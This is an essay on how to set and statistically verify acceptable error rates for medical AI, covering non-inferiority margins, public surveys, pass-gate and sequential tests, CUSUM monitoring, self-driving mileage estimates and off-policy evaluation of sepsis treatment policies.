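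Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* lists one AI as "noninferior" to a radiologist based on a statistical test with a P value of 0.10. That result doesn't rule out a shortfall that matters to patients. The AI detected 53 of the 56 patients with the condition, while the radiologist detected all 56, and the AI raised 148 false alarms to the radiologist's 90.

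The margin has to suit the illness. Uppsala University's *AI-based ECG diagnosis of heart attacks* estimates that emergency rooms miss about 5% of heart attacks. A margin of 1 percentage point, which the iCOMPARE trial of residents' hours used for deaths, would allow a fifth more missed heart attacks. For sore throats, a margin of several points might be harmless.

Misses and false alarms also need separate margins, or a single margin for their weighted harm. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that an AI which reports X-rays without a radiologist should be non-inferior to the reporting standards of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists. Developers can tune such systems to detect more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but the systems then correctly clear only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. If the only margin were for misses, these systems would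 pass no matter how many healthy people they sent for further tests.

Accepting a shortfall makes sense only if patients get something in return, such as a quicker diagnosis. Shortfalls can also add up. If each new AI only has to come within 3 percentage points of the one before, three successive replacements could lower detection from 90% to 81% without any of them failing its trial. Comparing every version with the original standard of care would prevent this.

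### Fixed ceilings on risk

Aviation and manufacturing set limits that don't depend on how well a human performs. US and European aviation rules require any failure that would normally destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance interprets as about once in a billion flight hours or less. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* explains that in manufacturing, an acceptable quality limit sets the maximum number of defective items allowed in a sample of a given size.

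British safety law is more flexible. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The country's workplace safety regulator also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable.

Aircraft engineers can reach very low failure rates by duplicating parts, so that one takes over when another breaks. A second copy of a diagnostic AI would not help in the same way, because some illnesses can't be detected from the information available. For example, an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, may look normal early in a heart attack. No diagnostic AI or doctor could therefore meet a limit of one miss per billion patients.

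A very strict ceiling is still reasonable for errors that a simple check can prevent. An AI should almost never recommend ten times the intended dose of insulin or a drug on the patient's allergy list, and separate software can block both. The British principle is useful even for an AI that already outperforms clinicians. If a cheap change would halve the AI's misses, the developer should make it, even though a comparison with clinicians would not require it.

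### What people say they would accept

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a radiology department in Copenhagen that introduced an AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The AI misclassified the first patient, and the team realised they had never decided how many mistakes to allow. At a morning meeting, they asked the department's staff, including secretaries and administrators, what error rates they would accept for this task. On average, the staff accepted 11.3% for human readers and 6.8% for AI.

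These averages cover 44 people and leave out one respondent who would have accepted 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would make them about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. The staff all answered the question about humans first, which could have influenced their answer about AI. In the department's evidence on actual performance, human readers had been wrong in 10% to 14% of cases and the AI in 13%, compared with experts. A limit of 6.8% would therefore have excluded an AI that was about as accurate as the people it was meant to help.

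Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, ran a larger and better designed survey in Sweden in 2025. They posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults from the general population, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the general population sample replied. The questionnaire described three tasks and how well humans do them, then asked how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

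For chest pain, the human benchmark was a nurse who correctly refers 84 of 100 emergencies and needlessly refers 66 of 100 other patients. Physicians required the AI to catch 95 of the emergencies, and the general population required all 100. Both groups wanted needless referrals cut to 50. They also demanded higher accuracy from the AI than from humans in the other two tasks, which were sorting patients with a sore throat and detecting heart attacks on an ECG.

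People could die if a health service followed these demands literally. For example, an AI might catch 90 of 100 chest-pain emergencies and needlessly refer 60 of 100 other patients. It would be better than the nurse on both counts, but both groups' limits would exclude it, and the nurse would miss six more of every 100 emergencies than the AI. An AI could meet the even stricter demand of no misses at all by declaring everybody ill, but it would then be useless, as Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*.

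A recent ECG system shows how far the technology is from meeting both demands at once. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested it on 5,031 patients. At a setting that caught 97.6% of heart attacks, it ruled out a heart attack in only 14% of patients. That is roughly one in six of those who weren't having one, whereas the Swedish respondents wanted an AI for chest pain to clear half. Combining it with a blood test raised the share of patients ruled out from 14% to 33%.

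People's answers also depend on what the survey offers them. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which an AI diagnoses a rash. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose one that was as good as a general practitioner and 33 points more likely to choose one that was better than a specialist. Having a clinician present added 18 points. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, eye patients cared mainly about the error rate and whether someone or something checked the result, and little about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

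So people may say that an AI must be nearly perfect when asked for an error limit, but accept a moderately good one when choosing between realistic options. Surveys that ask for limits are useful for showing which errors people fear most. I would not take their numbers as thresholds, because respondents did not have to consider what would happen to patients if the AI were rejected.

### Should an AI meet a stricter standard than a doctor?

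The philosophical debate about double standards for AI and doctors began with transparency. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, discuss whether medical AI should have to explain its decisions better than doctors do. Mainz and colleagues extend the debate to accuracy, and argue that cost and speed can justify using an AI that is less accurate than the available clinician.

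A less accurate AI can be justified by its lower price only if the savings go to other patients and help them enough. Mainz and colleagues give the example of a cheap AI that misses slightly more stomach cancers, with the savings spent on better treatment for broken ankles. Many people would reject that exchange even if the total benefit were greater, because a few patients would die so that many could recover a little better. Using a less accurate AI for a minor illness is easier to defend if the savings pay for treating a serious one.

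Mainz and colleagues base their case for speed on a hypothetical example about sepsis. Among 100 patients, clinicians miss five cases and raise five false alarms. Fifteen patients die: the five they missed and ten they diagnosed too late. An AI misses ten cases and raises ten false alarms, but it diagnoses patients hours earlier, so only the ten it missed die. The AI correctly assesses 80 patients, compared with the clinicians' 90, yet it saves five more lives. Mainz and colleagues say false alarms do little harm here because antibiotics and fluids are fairly safe for an individual patient.

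The example shows that diagnostic accuracy can be the wrong thing to measure, but it less clearly supports a lower standard for AI. If the standard is the number of deaths, the AI meets a higher standard than the clinicians do. A fast human team with the same results would be equally preferable.

By contrast, Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends a stricter standard of transparency for AI than for people. Human reasoning is also hard to inspect, but it is broadly similar from person to person and has a long record, so others know roughly what to expect from it. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and may go wrong in ways that no person would. Hill adds that a new kind of human with these features would deserve the same suspicion.

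Hill's argument also applies to accuracy if an AI's mistakes differ from a doctor's, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, an AI misread 14 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists had read correctly. One of these showed a bone disease that the AI's developers had not trained it to identify. A supervising radiologist might not be watching for a mistake that hardly any colleague would make, and a single model can repeat its mistake across many patients.

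These are good reasons for caution with a new system whose errors nobody has studied. They weaken as its record grows and its typical mistakes become known. If those mistakes are no more harmful than a doctor's and no harder to catch, I see little reason to demand a lower error rate merely because a machine makes them.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that even when an AI passes such a test, its superior accuracy alone can't create a legal duty for doctors to use it. The paper would leave that decision to bodies that set clinical standards, such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which can also consider whether hospitals are equipped to use the AI safely.

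### When doctors disagree about the right answer

An error rate requires a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct. Often this is a clinician's opinion. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a triage decision counted as correct if it matched the level of urgency a physician chose. By this measure, nurses were correct for 53.1% of children, the chatbot ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and the chatbot Grok 3 for 47.0%. These percentages don't show which children needed urgent care.

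Suppose a doctor is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, an AI is right in 95%, and their errors are independent. They agree in 86% of cases, when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). Anyone who counted every disagreement as the AI's mistake would put its error rate at 14%, nearly three times the true figure. An AI that copied every decision the doctor made would agree 100% of the time and still be wrong in 10% of cases. Utah's pass marks for an AI that renews prescriptions are based on agreement with doctors, so the results could overstate or understate the AI's error rate.

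An AI's rate of agreement with doctors is easier to judge alongside the rate at which doctors agree with one another. Two doctors who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree in 82% of cases. An AI that agrees with them in 86% of cases would look rather good by comparison. In practice, doctors tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate.

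Researchers also define agreement differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports "safe" triage rates from 81% to 97.6%. The lower figure counts only advice that agreed with a nurse's, while the higher one also counts advice that was more cautious, and some that was less cautious but still judged safe. Some conditions, such as essential tremor, are difficult even for experts to diagnose. *Machine Learning for Differentiating Essential Tremor* found reported accuracies of 60% to 100%, but warns that these reflect agreement with clinicians' diagnoses.

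For judging a diagnosis, a panel of experts is usually a better reference than one doctor, and a biopsy or a later blood test can be better still. For treatments, the best reference is what happens to the patient, since two different insulin doses may both be reasonable. But if a doctor overrides the AI's dose, nobody sees what that dose would have done.

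## How many cases show that an error rate is low enough?

An AI that makes no errors in 250 test cases may still make some later. Patients' safety depends on its true error rate, the share of cases it would get wrong if it kept handling the same kind of case indefinitely. Nobody can observe this rate directly. A test can only show which true rates would make the results very unlikely.

### What a clean record rules out

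Suppose an AI errs independently in each case with probability p. It gets each case right with probability 1 − p, so it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If its true error rate is 2%, the chance of 250 cases without an error is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. If the rate is 1%, the chance is about 8%.

By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would produce no errors in n cases less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The rule of three therefore states that if n cases produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 250 cases without an error, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%.

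*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and argues that every practising surgeon should know it. A complication that a surgeon has not seen in 30 operations could still affect up to about one patient in ten, even though the surgeon might think the technique safe.

The rule also gives the number of cases a test needs. To show that an AI recommends a tenfold overdose of insulin in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases with no such recommendation. A single one would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the hospital would then need about 47,000 cases. Even 47,000 may be too few if errors come in clusters. An AI that mishandles one uncommon drug may do so for every patient who takes it, and 30,000 cases from a clinic that never prescribes the drug would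 not reveal this.

People can easily mistake the bound for an estimate. Suppose a hospital must choose between an old AI with a known error rate of 1% and a new one that made no errors in 250 cases. If the hospital treats the new AI's bound of 1.2% as its error rate, it will keep the old one. But if it had considered every possible error rate equally likely before the test, the new AI's expected error rate afterwards would be 1/252, or about 0.4%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. They recommend starting from what is already known, such as how similar systems have performed. That makes sense for choosing between two treatments. The simple bound has an advantage for a licensing test, because a developer can't lower it by being optimistic about its own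 product.

### Passing and failing a fixed gate

Most tests allow some errors, because an AI with a true error rate of 1% would fail a 250-case test 92% of the time if it had to make no errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an AI that renews psychiatric prescriptions to agree with physicians in more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The AI can therefore disagree with physicians on at most four of the first 250 requests and at most nine of the next 1,000.

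The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of each permitted number of disagreements. The chance of exactly k disagreements in n cases is C(n, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where d is the true disagreement rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For an AI with a true agreement rate of 97%, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 disagreements in 250 cases are 0.05%, 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.8% and 7.2%, which add up to about 13%.

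| True agreement rate | Passes first gate (250 cases, at most 4 disagreements) | Passes second gate (1,000 cases, at most 9 disagreements) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | almost never |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 98.5% | 68% | 7% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The first gate passes about one in eight systems that agree 97% of the time and fails about one in nine that agree 99% of the time. The second gate is much better at stopping weak systems, but a system needs a true agreement rate of about 99.5%, well above the stated pass mark, to be fairly sure of passing.

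Passing a 98% gate doesn't show that an AI's true agreement rate is above 98%. An AI that disagrees in four of 250 cases passes, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6% at the usual 95% confidence. To establish a rate below 2% with that confidence, the gate could allow only one disagreement, and an AI with a true agreement rate of 99% would then pass just 29% of the time. With 250 cases, a stricter gate protects patients better but rejects more good systems.

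More cases would reduce both kinds of mistake. If the first gate kept its 98% pass mark but used 1,000 cases, the 97% system would pass about 2% of the time and the 99% system would fail less than 0.5% of the time.

Retakes make a gate much easier to pass. A system with 97% agreement that gets five attempts at the first gate, each with 250 new cases, has about a 50% chance of passing at least once. A regulator that allows a developer to try again after a minor change should count the earlier attempts or require a longer test.

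### Deciding after each case

A fixed gate produces a result only after the last case, even if an AI does so badly in the first 50 that it will obviously fail. But reviewers can't check the agreement rate after every case and stop as soon as it looks good, because a poor system would have hundreds of chances to pass by luck.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, solves this problem. The tester chooses an acceptable error rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁ and keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each error adds ln(p₁/p₀), and each correct case adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. The total measures how much better the results fit the unacceptable rate than the acceptable one.

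The tester also chooses α, the chance of failing a system whose error rate is p₀, and β, the chance of passing one whose error rate is p₁. The system fails if the total rises to ln((1 − β)/α) and passes if it falls to −ln((1 − α)/β). Testing continues while the total is between these limits. Drug trials use related rules to stop early.

Cai, Yue and colleagues applied these formulas to 12 first-year residents in China (*Learning curve for flexible bronchoscope-guided orotracheal intubation for anesthesiology residents*, 2023). The residents were learning to place a breathing tube using a flexible camera, and an instructor took over after two failed attempts on a patient. The researchers set the acceptable failure rate at 20%, the unacceptable rate at 40%, and α and β at 10%. After rescaling, each failure added 0.707 to a resident's total, each success subtracted 0.293, and the limits were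 2.24 and −2.24.

A resident who succeeds with the first eight patients reaches a score of −2.34 and passes, as two of the 12 residents did. A resident who fails once is at −2.22 after 11 patients, just short of the limit, and passes with the 12th patient, as four did. All 12 residents eventually passed, the slowest after 25 patients. Instructors had to take over for 24 of the 364 patients, and no patient's teeth or throat were injured.

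Cai and colleagues concluded that all the residents had achieved a success rate of at least 80%. The test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because it only compares a failure rate of 20% with one of 40%. Eight successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 31%. Still, the residents' median success rate after passing was 100%.

Stricter standards take many more cases to meet. *Achieving Lumbar Epidural Block Competency in Inexperienced Trainees* describes an earlier study by Kestin, in which trainees learned to give epidurals (injections near the spine that relieve pain in childbirth). Kestin set the acceptable failure rate at 5% and the unacceptable rate at 10%. Only four of the 12 trainees met the standard, and they took between 29 and 185 attempts to do so.

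A tester might set an AI's acceptable rate of disagreement at 1%, the unacceptable rate at 3%, and α and β at 5%. Each disagreement then adds 1.10 to the running total and each agreement subtracts 0.0204, with limits of 2.94 and −2.94. An AI with no disagreements passes after 145 cases, and each disagreement means it needs about 54 more agreements to pass. Three disagreements in the first 20 cases would fail it. If the true rate is either 1% or 3%, the test needs between 200 and 300 cases on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of cases and the same α and β needs a little over 500.

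The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant during the test, which is more realistic for a locked model than for one that is still learning. *Defining competency in flexible cystoscopy* followed one trainee learning to examine the bladder with a camera. The trainee failed in 38% of the first 128 procedures, 13% of the next 128 and 6% of the last 127. The overall failure rate, about 19%, was half the rate at the start of training and about three times the rate at the end.

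### Noticing when performance gets worse

After an AI passes the test, its error rate may rise because the patients change or a hospital starts using different equipment. If reviewers kept adding to the running total from the sequential test, thousands of correct cases would push it so low that a later run of errors would be hard to notice.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM chart, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero. If w is the score for the latest case, the rule is:

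new total = max(0, old total + w)

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it uses the scores from the previous example, 1.10 for an error and −0.0204 for a correct case, with a threshold of 3.3. An AI handles 200 cases without an error and then gets worse:

| Event | Total |
|---|---|
| 200 correct cases | 0 |
| Error | 1.10 |
| 30 correct cases, then an error | 1.58 |
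| 20 correct cases, then an error | 2.28 |
| 10 correct cases, then an error | 3.17 |
| 15 correct cases, then an error | 3.96 (alarm) |

The AI has made five errors in 280 cases, so it has still been correct 98.2% of the time overall. The chart signals an alarm because all five errors came in the last 80 cases.

A lower threshold lets the chart detect a real decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table gives approximate averages for the same chart.

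| Threshold | Cases until a false alarm, if the error rate stays at 1% | Cases until an alarm, if the error rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 340 | 75 |
| 2.2 | 1,200 | 135 |
| 3.3 | 4,000 | 210 |

At the highest threshold, patients suffer about six errors before the alarm, four more than at the old rate. At the lowest threshold, they suffer about two, but a hospital that handles 100 cases a day would have a false alarm roughly every three or four days.

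The number of cases before a false alarm also varies widely around these averages. With an average of 4,000 cases between false alarms, the chance of one in the first 1,000 cases is about one in five. If the monitoring goes on long enough, a false alarm is certain. An alarm should therefore lead first to closer supervision and a review of recent cases, unless the errors are so grave that the hospital should switch the AI off at once.

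Some patients are much more likely than others to have a bad outcome, whoever treats them. Steiner, Cook and colleagues adapted the chart to allow for this in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000). If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient who had a 1% risk adds 0.68 to the running total, while the death of a patient who had a 50% risk adds only 0.29. This makes a surgeon who takes on difficult operations less likely to set off a false alarm. If staff send an AI only easy cases, the same adjustment would stop it from looking better than it is, provided that someone other than the AI estimates each patient's risk.

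### How many miles a self-driving car needs

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND. Kalra and Paddock estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safer than human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

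That figure is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths at all. To show that one rate is lower than another, Kalra and Paddock used the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

in which λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ₁ is the car's true rate. The number 1.645 comes from requiring 95% confidence, and 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer, λ₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 11 billion miles.

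| Outcome | Miles with none, to match human drivers | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock did their study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and recommended adding simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

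Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

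Waymo has now driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about injuries, partly because its improvement over human drivers appears to be much larger than the 20% in RAND's example. For deaths alone, Waymo says it still has too few miles. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles, rather than 11 billion, would probably be enough to show that it was lower.

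### Subgroups, rare events and updates

A good overall record can hide a high error rate in a particular group. Suppose 25 of an AI's 250 clean cases involved patients over 80. For those patients, the test rules out only error rates above about 11%. To rule out error rates above 1.2% for them, the hospital would need 250 clean cases in that age group, or about 2,500 cases in all if it doesn't select patients by age.

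Waymo's results by city show the same effect. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Its cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, over which human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so having none is strong evidence that the cars are safer. In Atlanta they had driven 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

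Testing many groups separately also makes a good AI more likely to fail by chance. If an AI with 99% agreement had to pass Utah's first gate in each of ten groups, with 250 cases per group, it would fail in at least one group 68% of the time. A regulator could make each gate more lenient, but that would let through more systems that do badly in one group. The only way to avoid both rejecting good systems and passing bad ones is to test more cases in each group.

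Testing how an AI handles rare situations takes more cases, because a small sample may not include any. If a dangerous drug interaction arises in one prescription request in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that 250 requests will include none. To show that the AI mishandles fewer than 1% of these interactions, a hospital would need about 300 of them, which would take about 300,000 ordinary requests to collect. Testers can reduce that number by deliberately collecting such cases or inventing realistic ones, but they then have to show that the AI does equally well when the situation arises without warning in ordinary use.

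Freeway driving illustrates both problems. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. An average over hundreds of millions of miles on other roads is very weak evidence of how the cars handle roadworks on a freeway.

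The article also quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies, in effect, that dividing its miles by software version would leave too few for each comparison, and that it tests every new version before release. Miles pooled across versions are reasonable evidence of whether the programme as a whole has prevented injuries, but much weaker evidence about the newest version.

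The strictest approach restarts the count of cases after every update. If a hospital reviews 1,000 cases a month and the developer updates the AI monthly, even a perfect record can only show that a version's error rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that grave errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000 would take 30 months without an update. A less strict approach counts some of the old version's record towards the new one, especially if both give the same answers on a large set of stored cases. How much to count is a matter of judgement. An earlier record can be very misleading, as it was for the retrained sepsis model that missed about 50% more cases than its predecessor.

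A system that learns every week would have to handle 30,000 patients a week to show that each version's error rate is that low, and few hospitals could supply that many. For the most serious errors, separate software that blocks them is more practical, because the hospital can test it once and keep it unchanged while the AI learns.

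## How much can a system learn before it meets a patient?

A hospital can count a diagnostic system's misses and false alarms on stored cases, because each patient had the same illness whoever made the diagnosis. Treatment recommendations are harder to test this way, because a record shows only what happened after the dose the doctor gave. Researchers can try to estimate what a different dose would have done, let the system practise on simulated patients, or run it on the ward without acting on its output. These methods can expose many bad policies before they harm anyone, but none shows how real patients fare when they receive the treatment the system recommends.

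### Estimating results from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating from past records how well a new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain its basic method, importance sampling, using the treatment of sepsis as an example. The method gives each past patient a weight w and multiplies it by the patient's total score R. For N patients, the estimate is

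(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … ) / N

A patient's weight depends on every decision in their treatment:

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × (p₃/q₃) × …

Here p is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received at that point, and q is the probability that doctors would choose it.

Suppose doctors give drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, and a new policy always gives B. Patients who received A have a weight of 0/0.9, or 0, and patients who received B have a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 received B. If 80 of them survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 10 × 80/1,000, or 80%. One more death would lower the estimate by only 1 percentage point.

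Now suppose each patient's treatment involves three such decisions. Only about one patient in 1,000 receives B all three times, and that patient has a weight of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Even if giving B three times saves everyone, so that the right answer is 100%, the estimate depends on how many of these patients the 1,000 records happen to include:

| Patients who received B all three times | Chance | Estimated survival rate |
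|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 18% | 200% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 300% or more |

The estimates average 100%, but any single one may be absurd. Weighted importance sampling prevents estimates above 100% by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. But with only one matching patient, the estimate depends entirely on whether that patient lived.

Real treatment often involves many more decisions. Gottesman and colleagues' data included up to 20 per patient, and their unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of scores. Researchers describe this loss of information with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tests policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke. Its 44,894 patients had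 an effective sample size of about 94.

A common alternative is to train a second model to predict the score that follows each action, and then use its predictions to estimate the new policy's score. These estimates vary less, but they can be badly wrong about actions that doctors rarely took. One such model estimated a score of about 70 for a sepsis policy learned by Gottesman and colleagues, although saving every patient would have earned only about 50 over a stay of average length.

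### When the record omits the reason for a treatment

More data won't correct an estimate if doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the record. In this invented example, a drug lowers deaths among both severely and mildly ill patients, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
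| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

If the records include severity, a system can compare patients who were equally ill. Otherwise, the drug appears to raise the death rate from 18% to 33%, and a system that learns from these records will avoid it. Statisticians call this confounding. Doctors often act on things that nobody records, such as how a patient looks, and no statistical test can confirm that a database contains every factor that matters.

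Even when the records include severity, a system can learn to undertreat the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that their sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. Most had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no examples of leaving such patients untreated, so the algorithm rated that option above treatments with known poor results.

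Off-policy evaluation may not catch the mistake. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that a policy of never treating critically ill patients could score very well. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so the records of those who died would get weights close to zero and hardly affect the estimate.

The score can also introduce confounding. Rhee scored each stroke patient mainly by their disability after three months. By this measure the learned policy did slightly better than doctors, and adding a penalty for early deterioration made the advantage look very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). But disability after three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival, then scored only the difference between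 the actual and predicted outcomes. The policy's estimated advantage fell by three-quarters, from 0.0101 to 0.0025, and chance could easily explain what remained. This adjustment can also remove some of a treatment's real effect, but Rhee estimates it removes at most about 27%.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give.

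The developers used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one US teaching hospital. They broke each patient's care, for up to 72 hours, into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements to sort patients into 750 states. In each state the system could choose among 25 combinations of doses. It earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not. The developers built 500 versions, chose the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value, and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

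Weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician a score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If later rewards counted in full, these scores would correspond to about 8% of patients dying under the AI Clinician and 22% under the doctors. That would be an extraordinary improvement in a disease for which, Komorowski and colleagues noted, trials of new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. They also found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician recommended. But a patient who deteriorates unexpectedly may need unusual doses and is also more likely to die, so this pattern could arise even if the recommendations were no better than the doctors' choices.

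Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already tested a similar policy on patients from the same database. They compared it with the doctors' treatment, random treatment and no treatment. The four typical scores were fairly close, and most of the estimates varied widely. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors under one scoring method but not under another. The policies also depended on how the researchers grouped patients. When they re-sorted the patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the new policies matched the original's recommended treatment in only 26% of cases.

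*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a 2019 critique that this kind of learning may favour dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The usual treatments consistently score low in this group, while a rare treatment can score high because a few patients who received it happened to survive.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers replied to another critique, by Jeter and colleagues. They saw no indication that their policy favoured the least sick patients. They acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimate might be biased. They also argued that where the AI and the doctors disagreed, the records allow few conclusions about either. If so, the records only weakly support the claim that the AI's choices are better than the doctors'.

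Later systems often relied on the same kind of evidence. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that AI Clinician II scored higher than the original AI Clinician under three methods of off-policy evaluation. In the calculation, a single patient's statistical weight could reach 10 billion. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) concludes that reliable benchmarks for such systems are still hard to find.

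Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their system would need clinical trials. Such trials are rare for systems that learn from records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 healthcare studies of offline learning published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their policies prospectively on people, two used simulators, and 45 relied entirely on past records.

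### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower question of when to start one drug. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors usually give the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may then add a second, vasopressin, but the best time to add it is uncertain. Every hour, the system decided only whether to start vasopressin.

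The system learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the researchers evaluated it on records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, while doctors gave the drug to 31%. It would have started vasopressin earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When a patient's care matched the system's recommendation, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

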